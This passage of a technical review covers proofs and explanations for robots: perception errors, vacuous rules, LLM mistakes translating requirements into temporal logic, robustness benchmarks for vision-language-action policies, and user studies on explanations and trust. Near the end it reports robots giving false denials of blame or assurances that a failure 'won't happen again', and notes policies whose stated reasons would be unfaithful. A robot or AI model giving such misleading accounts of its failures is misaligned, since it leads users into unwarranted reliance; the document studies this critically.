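None of these four articles requires a proof that a robot obeys a rule. The Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in products such as machinery from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed later dates in November 2025. The EU's separate Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

Temel also proposes a way to keep such logs and tests it on a simulated warehouse robot. When a worker came within 1.5 metres, the robot stopped, and its log recorded that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. Full logs for 100,000 robots over six months would need more than 30 petabytes before compression.

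Temel reports that investigators could reconstruct 98.1% of the robot's decisions, but also that 23 of 500 records were incomplete, which would make the figure 95.4%. The score measures only whether the log contains an action, the alternatives and a reason, not whether the reason was true or the action safe. A robot that decided to drive into the worker would therefore score 100% if it logged all three.

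## When do proofs and explanations fail?

A robot can do harm even when the proof about its behaviour is valid and its explanation is faithful. Both depend on what the robot perceives, which property the engineers chose, how they modelled the robot and its surroundings, and which inputs they expected.

### False perception

A delivery robot drives towards a closed glass door. Its laser beams pass through the glass, so it believes that the way is clear. Engineers have proved that it drives forward only when it holds this belief, and it is still obeying that rule when it hits the door. When someone asks why it didn't stop, it answers that it believed the way was clear.

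The proof concerned the robot's beliefs, so the collision doesn't contradict it. The answer is also faithful, because the belief did produce the decision. Leaving out "I believed" would have made the answer worse by presenting a mistake as a fact. A bystander who can see the door may guess that the sensor missed the glass. The robot can't work this out by tracing its beliefs, because the trace ends at the observation.

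Small errors add up when a decision depends on several observations. If the arm gets each of the seven facts about the block scene right with probability 0.9, and the errors are independent, it will hold at least one false belief about 52% of the time (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52). To get all seven right 95% of the time, it would need about 99.3% accuracy on each.

Not every error matters for every action. Whether anything is on the orange block depends on only two of the seven facts, and the arm gets both right with probability 0.81. Errors are also rarely independent, because one cause, such as a knocked camera, can produce several at once. Without assuming independence, the probability that all seven facts are right could be anywhere from 0.3 (if errors never coincide) to 0.9 (if they always do).

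Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, measured how false perception affects a learned policy. Their policy first turns the camera image into a list of objects with positions, then chooses movements from the list and other inputs. In 200 simulated runs of putting groceries into a basket, they shuffled the listed positions but left the camera images correct, and the success rate fell from its usual 96.5% to 21.5%. An explanation that cited the listed positions would therefore describe something the policy uses, but it would be wrong whenever the list was wrong.

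One remedy is to track uncertainty. A perception system is calibrated if the observations it rates as 90% likely are true 90% of the time. Seshia and colleagues argue that the perception system must pass its uncertainty to the rest of the system, and that engineers must include it in the model they verify. Sridharan's robot discards this uncertainty when it records a likely observation as a fact. If the robot kept the probability, it could look again before a risky lift and include the probability in its explanation.

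Jansen and colleagues reported on a seminar that included a tutorial on conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set a safety margin. For example, if engineers compare 99 of a robot's distance measurements with the true distances and the 95th smallest error is 3 cm, the next error has at least a 95% chance of being 3 cm or less. A robot that has to stay at least 50 cm from people can then keep a measured distance of at least 53 cm. The guarantee holds only if the new measurement comes from the same conditions as the other 99, and it doesn't extend to all the measurements in a run together.

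Another remedy is to state what the proof assumes about perception in a form that the robot can test. Seshia and colleagues want engineers to look for assumptions that are sufficient for the property, easy to monitor and simple enough to explain to an operator. For the delivery robot, one assumption is that every obstacle reflects the laser. The laser alone can't test this, because a glass door that it fails to detect produces the same reading as an empty corridor. Glass reflects sound, so a robot with sonar could compare the two sensors' readings. If they disagreed, it could stop and explain that it can no longer be sure of avoiding obstacles.

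Engineers should ideally choose the weakest sufficient assumption, but this assumption may be too hard to monitor or explain. A stronger one makes the robot stop more often than necessary.

### Wrong properties

Suppose engineers prove this rule for a mobile robot:

□(person_detected → slow)

If the robot's person detector is broken and never reports anyone, the rule holds in every run, however fast the robot drives. The rule is then vacuously true, because its condition never arises. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the standard example, a requirement that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement, which is met by any system that never produces a request. Dennis and colleagues' cruise control rule, that the car accelerates only if it believes it is safe, is likewise true of a car that never accelerates.

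Engineers can detect this by checking a second formula, □¬person_detected. If it also holds in every run, the first result was vacuous. For linear temporal logic, detecting vacuity is in the same complexity class as model checking, so the extra check is not fundamentally harder than the original. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) also applies the idea to recorded runs, since a test run in which nobody came near the robot is no evidence that it slows down for people.

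An explanation can reveal the same fault if someone asks for it at the right moment. If the robot has just rushed past a person who then asks why it didn't slow down, the answer "I detected nobody" suggests that the detector failed.

Other faults arise when a language model translates a rule into logic. Take the rule "if a person is near, the robot moves slowly".

| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
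| □(near → slow) | The intended rule |
| □(slow → near) | The robot may be slow only when someone is near, and may be fast beside them |
| □(near ∧ slow) | Someone is always near and the robot is always slow |

Language models make mistakes when they translate requirements into formal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), they often swapped the two halves of an if-then requirement. Under another requirement, only the person who started a call could talk and the others could only listen, but the formulas often covered just one of these groups. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes an aerospace requirement in which GPT-4o left out the "implies" and then built further steps on the faulty formula.

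A proof of the reversed rule could be flawless. The robot's explanations would be faithful too, but most people would find "I can't slow down because nobody is near" odd.

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on three sets of robot instructions. A translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula. The last column shows the paper's own small translator, which can run on board a robot.

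| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | On-board translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit places, move objects, take photos | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Complex rules about coloured regions | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Even 97.2% may not be enough, because if a robot had ten such rules and their errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 75% of the time.

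The sentences about coloured regions come from Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. In their own tests, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 69% of abstract requirements correctly but only 48% of instructions for a robot moving among the regions. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. The tests differ too much to treat the rise from 48% to 74% as a measure of progress between models. Some apparent errors may come from faulty test sentences. Bayat and colleagues rewrote 29% of their paraphrases after a manual review, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

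Automatic checks catch few of these errors. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86.2% of a translator's outputs passed checks that they were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. So at least 58% of the outputs passed every check but had the wrong meaning.

Bayat and colleagues try to catch translation mistakes by turning the formula back into English with fixed templates and asking the user to confirm it. Their program then builds a controller from the formula. When a requirement was supported and correctly translated, the program found a controller 97% of the time, and all of those controllers obeyed their formulas. Translation was clearly the weak point, but they have not yet measured how often users catch a mistake.

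Users may not notice when a formal rule is wrong. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic rules would keep an agent safe and let it finish a game of capture the flag. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, which made them less accurate when the rules were inadequate. Engineers could also show users some of the runs that a formula allows. For example, a reversed rule might allow a run in which the robot speeds past a person, and users may recognise the error more easily in that run than in a sentence stating the rule.

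### Wrong models

The arm's 0.957 probability of putting the ball on the orange block is based on a model in which 2% of pick-ups end with the object on the floor. Suppose engineers got the 2% from 100 trials with two such falls. The true rate could easily be 4%. If slips that leave the object in place still happen 8% of the time, the probability of finishing would then be (0.88/0.92)² ≈ 0.91, below the required 0.95. The original calculation would be wrong about the arm because the model was wrong, even though the arithmetic was correct. The arm's answer to "what would happen if you tried?" would be too optimistic for the same reason.

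Engineers can check a range of models instead of one. Seshia and colleagues mention a type of Markov decision process whose probabilities are uncertain, and a talk in Jansen and colleagues' report describes controllers designed for the worst case in a set of models. If falls happen on 1% to 4% of pick-ups, the probability of finishing is about 0.91 to 0.98. The engineers then know that 100 trials were too few to decide whether the arm meets its requirement.

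A range of probabilities doesn't help if the model leaves out an event, such as a person moving the target while the robot works. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests learned policies under such events in simulation. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs when an object's destination was changed before the run began, but in only 29.2% when it changed during the run. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success when they were present from the start and 60.8% when they came later, so engineers need to test changes at both times.

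The design by Street and colleagues also covers what a robot should do when a monitor detects that reality no longer matches the model. The robot compares the event with descriptions of earlier anomalies. If it finds a match, it uses the stored recovery. Otherwise, it uses answer set programming to look for the cause, then stores the new anomaly and its recovery. For example, a robot museum guide that can't see an artwork might discover that somebody has moved it. The robot can then explain the problem to visitors, and the engineers know which part of their model is out of date.

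Robots that learn can also invalidate proofs about themselves. The table shows which results engineers need to recheck if they originally proved them for every run that the robot's axioms allow.

| Change in the robot's knowledge | Runs the axioms allow | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| It learns that an action is impossible | Fewer | Liveness, because the goal may now be out of reach |
| It forgets such a rule | More | Safety and liveness |
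| It learns a new effect of an action | Different ones | Safety and liveness |
| It learns a fact that overrides a default | Possibly more | Safety and liveness |

The last row may be surprising because new knowledge can permit an action that was previously forbidden. Suppose the arm is not allowed to put anything on an unstable block. Once someone tells it that the large red block is glued to the small blue one, it is allowed to put the ball on the stack. If the remark was false, the stack could fall.

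Engineers can sometimes reuse part of a proof when a system changes. The induction proof for the arm considers one step at a time, so if only the rules for picking up have changed, they need to recheck just the pick-ups. Retraining a network can change its output for every input, so they usually have to repeat the whole proof. Seshia and colleagues say that verification must either allow for such changes in advance or be repeated step by step as the system learns.

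Explanations have a similar problem with time. If someone asks about yesterday's lift, the robot has to use the axioms it had yesterday. Otherwise, it might give a reason it learned only afterwards.

### Changed inputs

Learned policies can fail when their visual or text input changes in ways that seem irrelevant to the task. The Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle failed when researchers made the paddle invisible. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar weaknesses in vision–language–action models by changing one thing at a time in the simulated LIBERO tasks, such as the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the layout of the objects or the wording of the instruction.

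The first three rows of the table give their results. The other rows are for later policies on the finished benchmark of 10,030 tasks. *CogACT2* (2026) reports the figures for π0.5, and *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026) report the rest. A dash means no figure is available.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Layout | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 81.5% |
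| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | – | 78.4% | 73.6% | 84.5% | 80.8% |
| MachEmbodied-U0 | 99.0% | 70.2% | 75.7% | – | 90.4% |
| ΔWAM | – | 60.9% | 96.2% | 58.4% | 91.2% |

Some of the changes were large, such as moving the camera up to twice as far away, so a lower score does not always mean that a policy is fragile. The later policies no longer collapse, but each still has a weakness. A good score on the unchanged tasks is also a poor guide to robustness. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the ranking of six models on ordinary tasks did not predict how robust they were.

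Fei and colleagues found a worrying reason for the good results on wording. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success rates fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object. If such a robot said "I picked up the soup because you asked me to", the answer would sound right and match the instruction, but it would not be faithful, because the robot would have picked up the soup anyway.

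*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behaviour. Policies reached for where an object usually stood even after the researchers had removed it, and carried out the usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters. The next table gives the paper's figures for π0 and π0.5, followed by figures for two later models from *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) and *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026).

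| Policy | Unchanged | Reworded | Objects altered | Positions changed | Task changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | – | 95.8% | 96.0% | 20.8% | 0.75% |
| PatchWAM | 98.4% | 96.8% | 80.8% | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Reasoning model trained in simulation | – | 73.3% | 60.2% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

A policy that repeats a memorised movement can do well in the first three columns because the object positions and the task are unchanged. The reasoning model does worse than π0.5 in those columns but much better when positions or tasks change.

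The last column needs some caution because, as Singh and Kanjilal point out, the score depends on which instruction the testers gave the policy. In an independent test that used the instruction for the new task, π0.5 scored 26%, which is still low but far from zero.

Training on varied data helps a policy handle changes, mainly of the kinds included in the data. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied runs. Its success rate with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Singh and Kanjilal trained their policy on many layouts and gave it the objects' positions directly. Its success rate averaged 55% when positions or tasks changed, and 72% across all types of change, compared with 53% for the best earlier policy they list. The policy did worst in a test that varied the objects' appearance,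 which they had not varied in training.

A language model can instead write a program for each task. In *ASPIRE* (2026), such programs succeeded in 95% of runs on one group of changed tasks and 45% on another. People can read and trace a program, so it provides more material for an explanation than a neural network does.

Faults in other parts of a robot can be just as damaging. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 kinds of disturbance to seven policies, and their success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, cutting success rates to about a third of their usual level. Errors in the robot's estimate of its gripper's position were the next most harmful. Success rates may understate the problem, because *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that the robots' movements also changed in runs that succeeded.

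All these scores come from simulators, so the gap between simulation and reality applies to them too. A proof can also stop applying when the robot's inputs change. For instance, a proof that covers only tiny camera movements doesn't apply after someone knocks the camera well out of place. Engineers can have the robot check for this, for example by looking for marks on the table that should appear at known points in the image. If the marks are elsewhere, the robot can stop and report that its camera has moved.

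## Do explanations help the people who ask for them?

When a robot arm explains a lift by saying "I observed nothing on the orange block", a person who can see the blue block there could stop it. Only experiments can show whether people act on such explanations. Sridharan's tests on block scenes compared the robot's answers with reference answers and involved no human judges. Other researchers have run studies with people, which measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse.

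| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | People rank or rate explanations | Whether the explanation they like is any use to them |
| Understanding | People rate their own understanding, or predict what the robot will do | For self-ratings, whether they really understand |
| Trust | People rate the robot, or choose whether to rely on it | Whether the robot deserves it |
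| Warranted trust | Researchers compare how often people rely on the robot when it is right and when it is wrong | Whether the result holds for other robots and tasks |

*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) uses the term "trust calibration" for matching people's trust to what the robot can do. People with too little trust leave a good robot unused, and people with too much rely on it when they shouldn't.

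Questionnaires may not distinguish well between people's satisfaction with a robot's explanations and their trust in the robot. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), the two had a correlation of 0.949, so the trust scores added little information beyond the satisfaction scores.

### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff used an online survey to test the explanations that his method produces when it uses the foil as a filter. Of the 161 responses, he discarded 30 from people who failed an attention check and 27 from people whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104.

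Winikoff randomly assigned participants to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. All participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. In the first scenario, the robot takes ingredients from the cupboard. The full explanation gives five reasons, including that the robot wants to make pancakes, while the contrastive explanation gives only one, that all the ingredients are at home. At the end, all participants compared the two explanations for each scenario.

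Contrastive explanations led to higher trust than full ones for both the pancake robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of explanation had no effect on trust. Neither type raised trust significantly compared with no explanation. The size of the effect is less certain because two passages of the paper appear to swap the two systems' medians for full explanations (3.0 and 3.17 out of 5), so the tests are a better guide than the medians.

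The other results varied by scenario. The last column lists the significant differences in whether people believed the system had done what it should.

| Scenario | Preferred explanation | Belief that the system acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| 2. Robot mixes by hand | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
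| 3. Robot flips a pancake with a spatula | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| 4. Drone flies towards a charging station | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| 5. Drone hands over supplies | No clear preference | No significant difference |
| 6. Drone flies to the depot | No clear preference | No significant difference |

In scenarios 3 and 4, people preferred the full explanation, but those who had received it were less confident in the system than those who had received no explanation (p = 0.010 and 0.012). A designer who relied only on people's preferences would have chosen the explanation that lowered their confidence.

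People's ratings of their own understanding differed in only one scenario, where they were higher with the contrastive explanation (p = 0.041). This is weak evidence, because six independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about 22% of the time by chance. Ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ in any scenario.

Winikoff suspects that full explanations can lower trust because they are too long or too complex. He also thinks people may dislike a contrastive explanation if they had not considered its foil, such as tossing the pancake in scenario 3. The foil in scenario 4 is even odder. The drone's battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station, but the contrastive explanation is that it did this "instead of charging the battery" because it was not at the station. This leaves out the low battery, which is what most people would want to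 know about.

The design can't show whether the contrastive explanations earned more trust because they were shorter or because they gave different reasons, since they always did both. The full explanations in scenarios 5 and 6 also seem to contain a mistake, as they mention a task to guide the first responder when the drone's job is to deliver supplies. Readers who noticed may have trusted the drone less, but this can't explain the result with the pancake robot.

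The comparison with no explanation is also uneven, because only the people who received an explanation answered nine questions about it before they rated their trust. Being asked nine times to find fault with the explanation might have made them more doubtful.

### Does a longer explanation put people off?

An earlier experiment found no sign that people prefer the shortest explanations. Winikoff and Sidorenko asked people to imagine a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket home, and to rank five explanations. The favourite gave two beliefs, that no bicycle was available and that money was available. It also gave a valuing, that the bus was quicker than walking and the assistant believed speed mattered most to the user. The longest explanation and one that gave only the valuing tied for second place. The two shortest explanations, which had no valuing, came last.

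The odds that people would prefer an explanation were about 11 times as high when it included a valuing, compared with 2.3 times for beliefs and 1.7 times for desires. The odds fell by about two thirds when the explanation said that the assistant bought the ticket to make the bus trip possible. However, only the longest explanation said this, so people may have been reacting to its length.

The reasons people want also depend on what they already know. In *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein (2020) tested a small humanoid robot, a Nao, with 19 children and 19 parents at a camp for children with diabetes. The robot described nine things it had done for an imaginary boy called Jimmy and offered two explanations for each. For example, it said it had told Jimmy to take dextrose either because it wanted to teach him to cope with low blood sugar (a goal) or because he did not yet know how to correct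 it (a belief). The median child chose the goal explanation 67% of the time, and the median adult chose it 78% of the time.

In the kitchen survey by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, explanations that gave only the overall goal were among the least useful. Kaptein points to earlier studies in which people who knew the subject preferred explanations based on goals and novices preferred ones based on beliefs, and these families knew diabetes well. But expertise can't fully explain the difference, because everyone knows how a kitchen works. A simpler reason is that the person in the kitchen had set the robot's goal and so already knew it, while the robot at the camp had chosen what to teach.

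### Three months with a robot that explains itself

Most of these studies last less than an hour. Kaptein also followed 48 children with diabetes, aged 6 to 14, who used a health app for two and a half to three months. They met a physical Nao robot at the hospital and had a virtual version on a tablet at home. The app sometimes listed four tasks and recommended the first. Each child alternated between getting no explanation, a goal ("I want you to learn…") and the same goal in emotional terms ("It would make me happy if you learn…").

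Children followed 23% of the recommendations that came without an explanation, 7% of those explained with a goal and 11% of those explained with emotional wording. Only 15 children provided data for this comparison. The overall effect was significant (p = 0.037), but comparisons between pairs of conditions were inconclusive after correction for multiple comparisons. When Kaptein combined the two kinds of explanation, children followed 9% of the explained recommendations, significantly less than the 23% for those without an explanation.

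He suggests that the children may not have read the longer text, may have thought they already knew what the task would teach, or may have resisted being told what was good for them. If they had ignored the text and picked one of the four tasks at random, they would have followed about 25% of the recommendations. The 23% is close to that, but the 9% is far below it, so children probably avoided the explained task or closed the list. This need not be bad, because a child who learns that a quiz is about low blood sugar, and already knows the subject well, is right to choose something else.

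The explanations were also not very good. Most tasks served several learning goals, and the app mentioned only one, chosen at random.

The children rarely asked for explanations, which is the more discouraging result for explanation on demand. During quizzes and tips, they could press a question mark to see why the robot had chosen that question or tip. Only three children did so in both styles of explanation, too few for Kaptein to compare the two. The app had already shown an explanation without being asked in about a fifth of cases, which may have satisfied the others or put them off.

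### Robots that fail in front of people

A robot's mistakes give people a stronger reason to want an explanation. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot called TIAGo. They programmed it to fail in three of the puzzles by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. Afterwards it responded in one of three ways:

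- It carried on as if nothing had happened.
- It said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing.
- It said exactly what had gone wrong and apologised. If it had misplaced or dropped a piece, it also corrected the mistake.

Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 to 5.69 after the first failure. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to grip one, both kinds of admission led to higher trust than silence. When it froze, its response made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because it had already recovered by the time it spoke.

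The vague admission did about as well as the exact one, even though the exact one came with a repair. An apology, or any sign that the robot had noticed the failure, may therefore matter more than the explanation. The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the apology, because the robot never explained a failure without apologising. Some of the extra trust was probably warranted, since a robot that notices and repairs its mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't. The participants could see each failure, so the study doesn't show whether an explanation would help them find one they had missed.

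### When more trust means worse decisions

In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), participants did 60 rounds of a simulated hospital job. In each round, they could send a robot to deliver medicine on its own or steer it themselves. When the robot worked alone, it failed a quarter of the time, and after each failure it gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers fitted a model with two levels of trust, high and low, to the choices of 16 people.

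| After the robot's delivery | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial of blame | 88% | 0% |

With so few people, the estimated differences between messages are imprecise. Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that long explanations repair trust best and denials preserve it best, but advise against false denials.

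The scoring rules suggest that participants would have been better off with less trust. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand always earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average. It would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering by hand. In the model, participants had an estimated 94% chance of starting with low trust, which was warranted, and any message that raised their trust made them more likely to lose points. One of the long explanations said that someone had cleaned the camera lens, "so this won't happen again", but the failure rate never changed.

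### Do explanations help people to catch errors?

Suppose a robot arm proposes 100 lifts, 80 safe and 20 unsafe, and a person approves or stops each one. The numbers below are invented.

| | Approves safe lifts | Approves unsafe lifts | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanation A | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 78 |
| With explanation B | 68 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82 |

Explanation A produces more trust, since the person approves 94 lifts with it and 74 with explanation B, but B leads to better decisions, preventing 12 more unsafe lifts. A study in which every lift was safe would have favoured A.

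Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, describe the theory behind explanations like B, which is that people who understand more accurately how a robot decides should be better at judging how far to trust it. Results from other research are mixed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people abandoned their own answer for an AI system's suggestion. One group of participants, shown one type of explanation, switched to correct suggestions 76.7% of the time and to wrong ones 73.3% of the time, so the explanations hardly helped them to tell the two apart. Written explanations worked better for people with experience of AI, who switched to correct suggestions 51.1% of the time and to wrong ones 36.9% of the time. They trusted the system less but were better at judging when to trust it. The experiment involved advice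 rather than a robot's actions.

Noticing a possible error may not stop people from relying on a robot either. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family's healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to follow the robot, and many did so even when they suspected it was malfunctioning or somebody had interfered with it. They over-relied on it whether it communicated with low or high transparency.

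A robot can behave correctly but give a wrong explanation. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car that always drove correctly. They saw each scene with an accurate explanation, one that described the action correctly but gave a wrong reason, and one that got both wrong. When the explanation contained errors, people were less comfortable relying on the car and rated its driving ability lower, although the driving was identical. Seeing all three versions may have helped them notice errors that a real passenger would miss.

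Whether those passengers judged the car fairly depends on where its explanations come from. If an explanation gives the car's actual reason for acting, a wrong reason means that the car did the right thing by luck, and a sensible passenger should trust it less. But if a separate program makes up the explanation afterwards, the mistake isn't evidence about how well the car drives. A passenger who hears only the explanation can't tell which of these produced it.
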